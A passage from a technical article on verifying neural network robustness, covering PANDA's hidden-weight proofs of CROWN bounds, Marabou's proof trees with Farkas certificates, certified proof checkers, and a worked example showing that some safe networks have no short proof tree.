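Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on a single processor core, mostly with digit classifiers trained on MNIST. The largest networks had 2.9 million parameters. With ReLU, a proof took 226 seconds to generate on average, was 17 megabytes long and took 9.6 seconds to check. With sigmoid or tanh, proving took about 330 seconds and checking about 14. The code left out the steps that hide the weights, which they expect to add only a small constant factor to the proving time.

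FairProof, an earlier system for proving fairness and robustness, goes through activation patterns and handles networks with only about 100 parameters. On the smallest MNIST network, with 20 units per hidden layer, four of its five attempts ran for over an hour without finishing, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes. PANDA took 23 seconds on the same network. On FairProof's own tiny network, PANDA needed about half the proving time, but its proof was 200 times as long.

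The main reason to use PANDA is to hide the weights. A verifier allowed to read them can run CROWN directly. On the largest ReLU network, this takes 0.44 seconds, about a twentieth of the time needed to check the proof.

A more serious limitation is that the proof shows only that rounded numbers satisfy rounded equations. Zhong and colleagues say they have not established that this implies robustness, even for the quantized network. One possible source of error is that PANDA rounds down whenever it rescales a number, which is safe for a lower bound but can push an upper bound below the true maximum.

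On each MNIST network tested, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by an average of at most 6.3 percent. PANDA certified every property in the tests, but CROWN had already certified all of them, so the tests don't show whether PANDA would ever certify a property that CROWN rejects. Zhong and colleagues say that Azkaban, a system developed at the same time, rounds in a provably safe way but has slower and larger proofs.

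### When the lines are too loose

CROWN can fail on a safe network. Consider the scaled-down network from the discussion of grids,

$$400\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.499) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.500) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501)\big],$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. Its largest output is 0.4, and outputs of 1/2 or more are bad. CROWN's upper lines for the outer units are $0.501x$ and $0.499x$, and its lower line for the middle unit is $x - 0.5$. The upper bound is therefore

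$$400\,\big[0.501x - 2(x - 0.5) + 0.499x\big] = 400(1 - x),$$

which reaches 400 at $x = 0$, a thousand times the true maximum. α-CROWN can also choose lower slopes between 0 and 1, but even the best slope, 1/2, only reduces the bound to 200. The three ReLU terms nearly cancel, but the lines for the separate units don't.

Every ReLU unit whose interval crosses 0 makes the bounds less precise, and this imprecision compounds from layer to layer (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*). Some training methods counteract this by favoring networks whose bounds stay tight.

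The success rate varies widely. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, CROWN certified at least 93 images for every MNIST network. For a network that distinguishes human text from text written by a robot, it certified only 3 of 100 properties. Some of the other 97 may be false, but we can't tell which from CROWN's failure to certify them.

### Splitting the region into cases

Complete tools such as Marabou deal with loose bounds by splitting on a ReLU unit. They consider the case where the unit is active and the case where it is inactive, and split again if a case is still undecided. In the example, one split on the middle unit is enough:

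- If $x \le 0.5$, the middle unit outputs 0. The third unit's total is negative, so it outputs 0 as well. The first unit outputs at most 0.001, so the network's output is at most 0.4.
- If $x \ge 0.5$, the first unit outputs $x - 0.499$ and the middle one $x - 0.5$. The third unit's total is at least −0.001, so ReLU raises it by at most 0.001, and the unit outputs at most $x - 0.5$. The bracket is then at most 0.001, and the network's output is again at most 0.4.

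The splits form a tree. Each undecided case branches in two, and each leaf is a case without violations. To check the tree, we need a reason to believe each leaf, and Farkas' lemma provides one. Suppose a leaf contained the two conditions

$$x + y - 3 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 4 - 2x - 2y \ge 0.$$

Adding twice the first to the second gives $-2 \ge 0$, so no $x$ and $y$ can satisfy both. The multipliers 2 and 1 are a certificate that anyone can check by multiplying and adding. By Farkas' lemma, every system of linear inequalities without a real solution has such a certificate. In the case $x \ge 0.5$ above, adding the conditions cancels $x$ in the same way, and a bad output would require $0.001 \ge 0.00125$.

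*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou to record the tree and the multipliers while it searches. For each variable, Marabou keeps one list of multipliers for the current upper bound and one for the lower bound, and updates them whenever a bound improves. The proof therefore doesn't have to include the thousands of intermediate bounds that a search can produce.

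In tests of four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, Marabou found no violation in 113 of the 180 combinations. The trees for these 113 had over 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each, whereas a network with 300 ReLU units has $2^{300}$ activation patterns. Recording the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average. With one multiplier per equation, a typical proof would take roughly 30 to 60 megabytes.

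Seventy-seven of these leaves failed the check, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou, and only 97 of the 113 proofs passed at every leaf. cvc5, a separate solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed each of the 77 leaves in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions about them were correct despite the faulty certificates.

### Checking the checker

Isac and colleagues' checker is much simpler than Marabou. It walks through the tree, confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU unit, and multiplies out the certificates. But it could also contain bugs, and like Marabou, it uses floating-point numbers.

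In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant, using exact arithmetic. They also proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a tree, no assignment satisfies the equations, bounds and ReLU conditions at its root. The proof works from the leaves up to the root. At a leaf, it uses the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that conditions with a Farkas certificate have no solution. At a split, it shows that any solution must belong to one of the two cases.

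The checker accepted all 456 proofs it was tested on, each at most 5 megabytes. The proofs were for a collision predictor with 137 ReLU units and a robot controller with 32. Checking took about 25 seconds on average for the collision predictor and 27 for the robot, more than four times as long as Marabou's search. The original checker took a few hundredths of a second or less. The theorem starts from the equations at the root, so the result still depends on the network having been translated into those equations correctly.

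The proofs in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) leave out the certificates and list only the splits. The checker solves each leaf again with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program that users have to trust. In return, the format works with other verification tools, including α,β-CROWN.

The tool NeuralSAT and this checker together finished 363 of 400 safe properties within 1,000 seconds each, on 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. Marabou and its own checker finished 70. Most trees had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but the largest had over 10,000. Duong and colleagues chose properties already known to be true, so these success rates don't show how often a tool would fail on a safe network that nobody has yet verified.

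### Do these methods make counting pointless?

The numbers in this comparison come from different networks, so they only indicate orders of magnitude:

| | Linear bounds | Tree of cases | Count on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it miss a true property? | Yes, if the bounds are too loose | No, given enough time | No, given enough time |
| Proof size | 17 to 32 MB for 2.9 million parameters | Tens of MB for ACAS Xu, exponential at worst | 3 MB for ACAS Xu at 8 bits per input |
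| Prover's time | Minutes | The search plus about 6 percent, exponential at worst | Years for ACAS Xu at 8 bits per input |
| Result when no safety proof exists | No conclusion | A violating input | The exact number of violations |

The first two methods also cover real-valued inputs, while the count takes the quantized network's rounding into account.

It therefore makes sense to try linear bounds first, then a tree. If a tool can find a short tree, counting adds only the number of violations, which is zero for a safe network.

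But unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no short tree. For trees that split only on ReLU units, we can give a concrete example by adapting one that Robert Jeroslow used in 1974 to show a weakness of case-splitting in integer programming.

Suppose a network has 61 inputs between 0 and 1 that add up to 30.5, and it outputs the sum of $|x_i - \frac12|$ over all inputs. An output of 30.5 or more is a violation. Such an output would require every input to be 0 or 1, but 61 such numbers can't add up to 30.5. The network is therefore safe, and its largest output is 30.

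Each term uses two ReLU units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \frac12)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\frac12 - x_i)$. As in the toy network, their upper lines add up to a constant, here 1/2, so before a split the linear bounds allow the term its largest value at every $x_i$. Splitting on one of the units fixes which side of 1/2 the input lies on, and a bad output then requires that input to be exactly 0 or exactly 1. But as long as fewer than 30 inputs are fixed at 0 and fewer than 30 at 1, the others can still take fractional values that make up the total. Every leaf is therefore at least 30 splits deep, so the tree has over a billion leaves.

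A prover that goes through all activation patterns would do even worse, because a tree never needs more leaves than there are patterns. However, the binary decision diagrams of Couillard and colleagues would work well here if the inputs lie on a grid. With inputs in steps of 1/8, a diagram mainly stores running totals with fewer than 500 possible values. An interactive proof based on these diagrams would be feasible for both the prover and the verifier. This advantage depends on the network's simple structure, and nobody has shown that trained networks have such a structure. A tool that supports integer arithmetic could also prove the property directly, as we just did.

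If a tree is too long to send, the prover could commit to it and prove that a checker would accept it, much as PANDA does for a run of CROWN. The verifier would not have to read the tree, but the prover would still have to build all of it.
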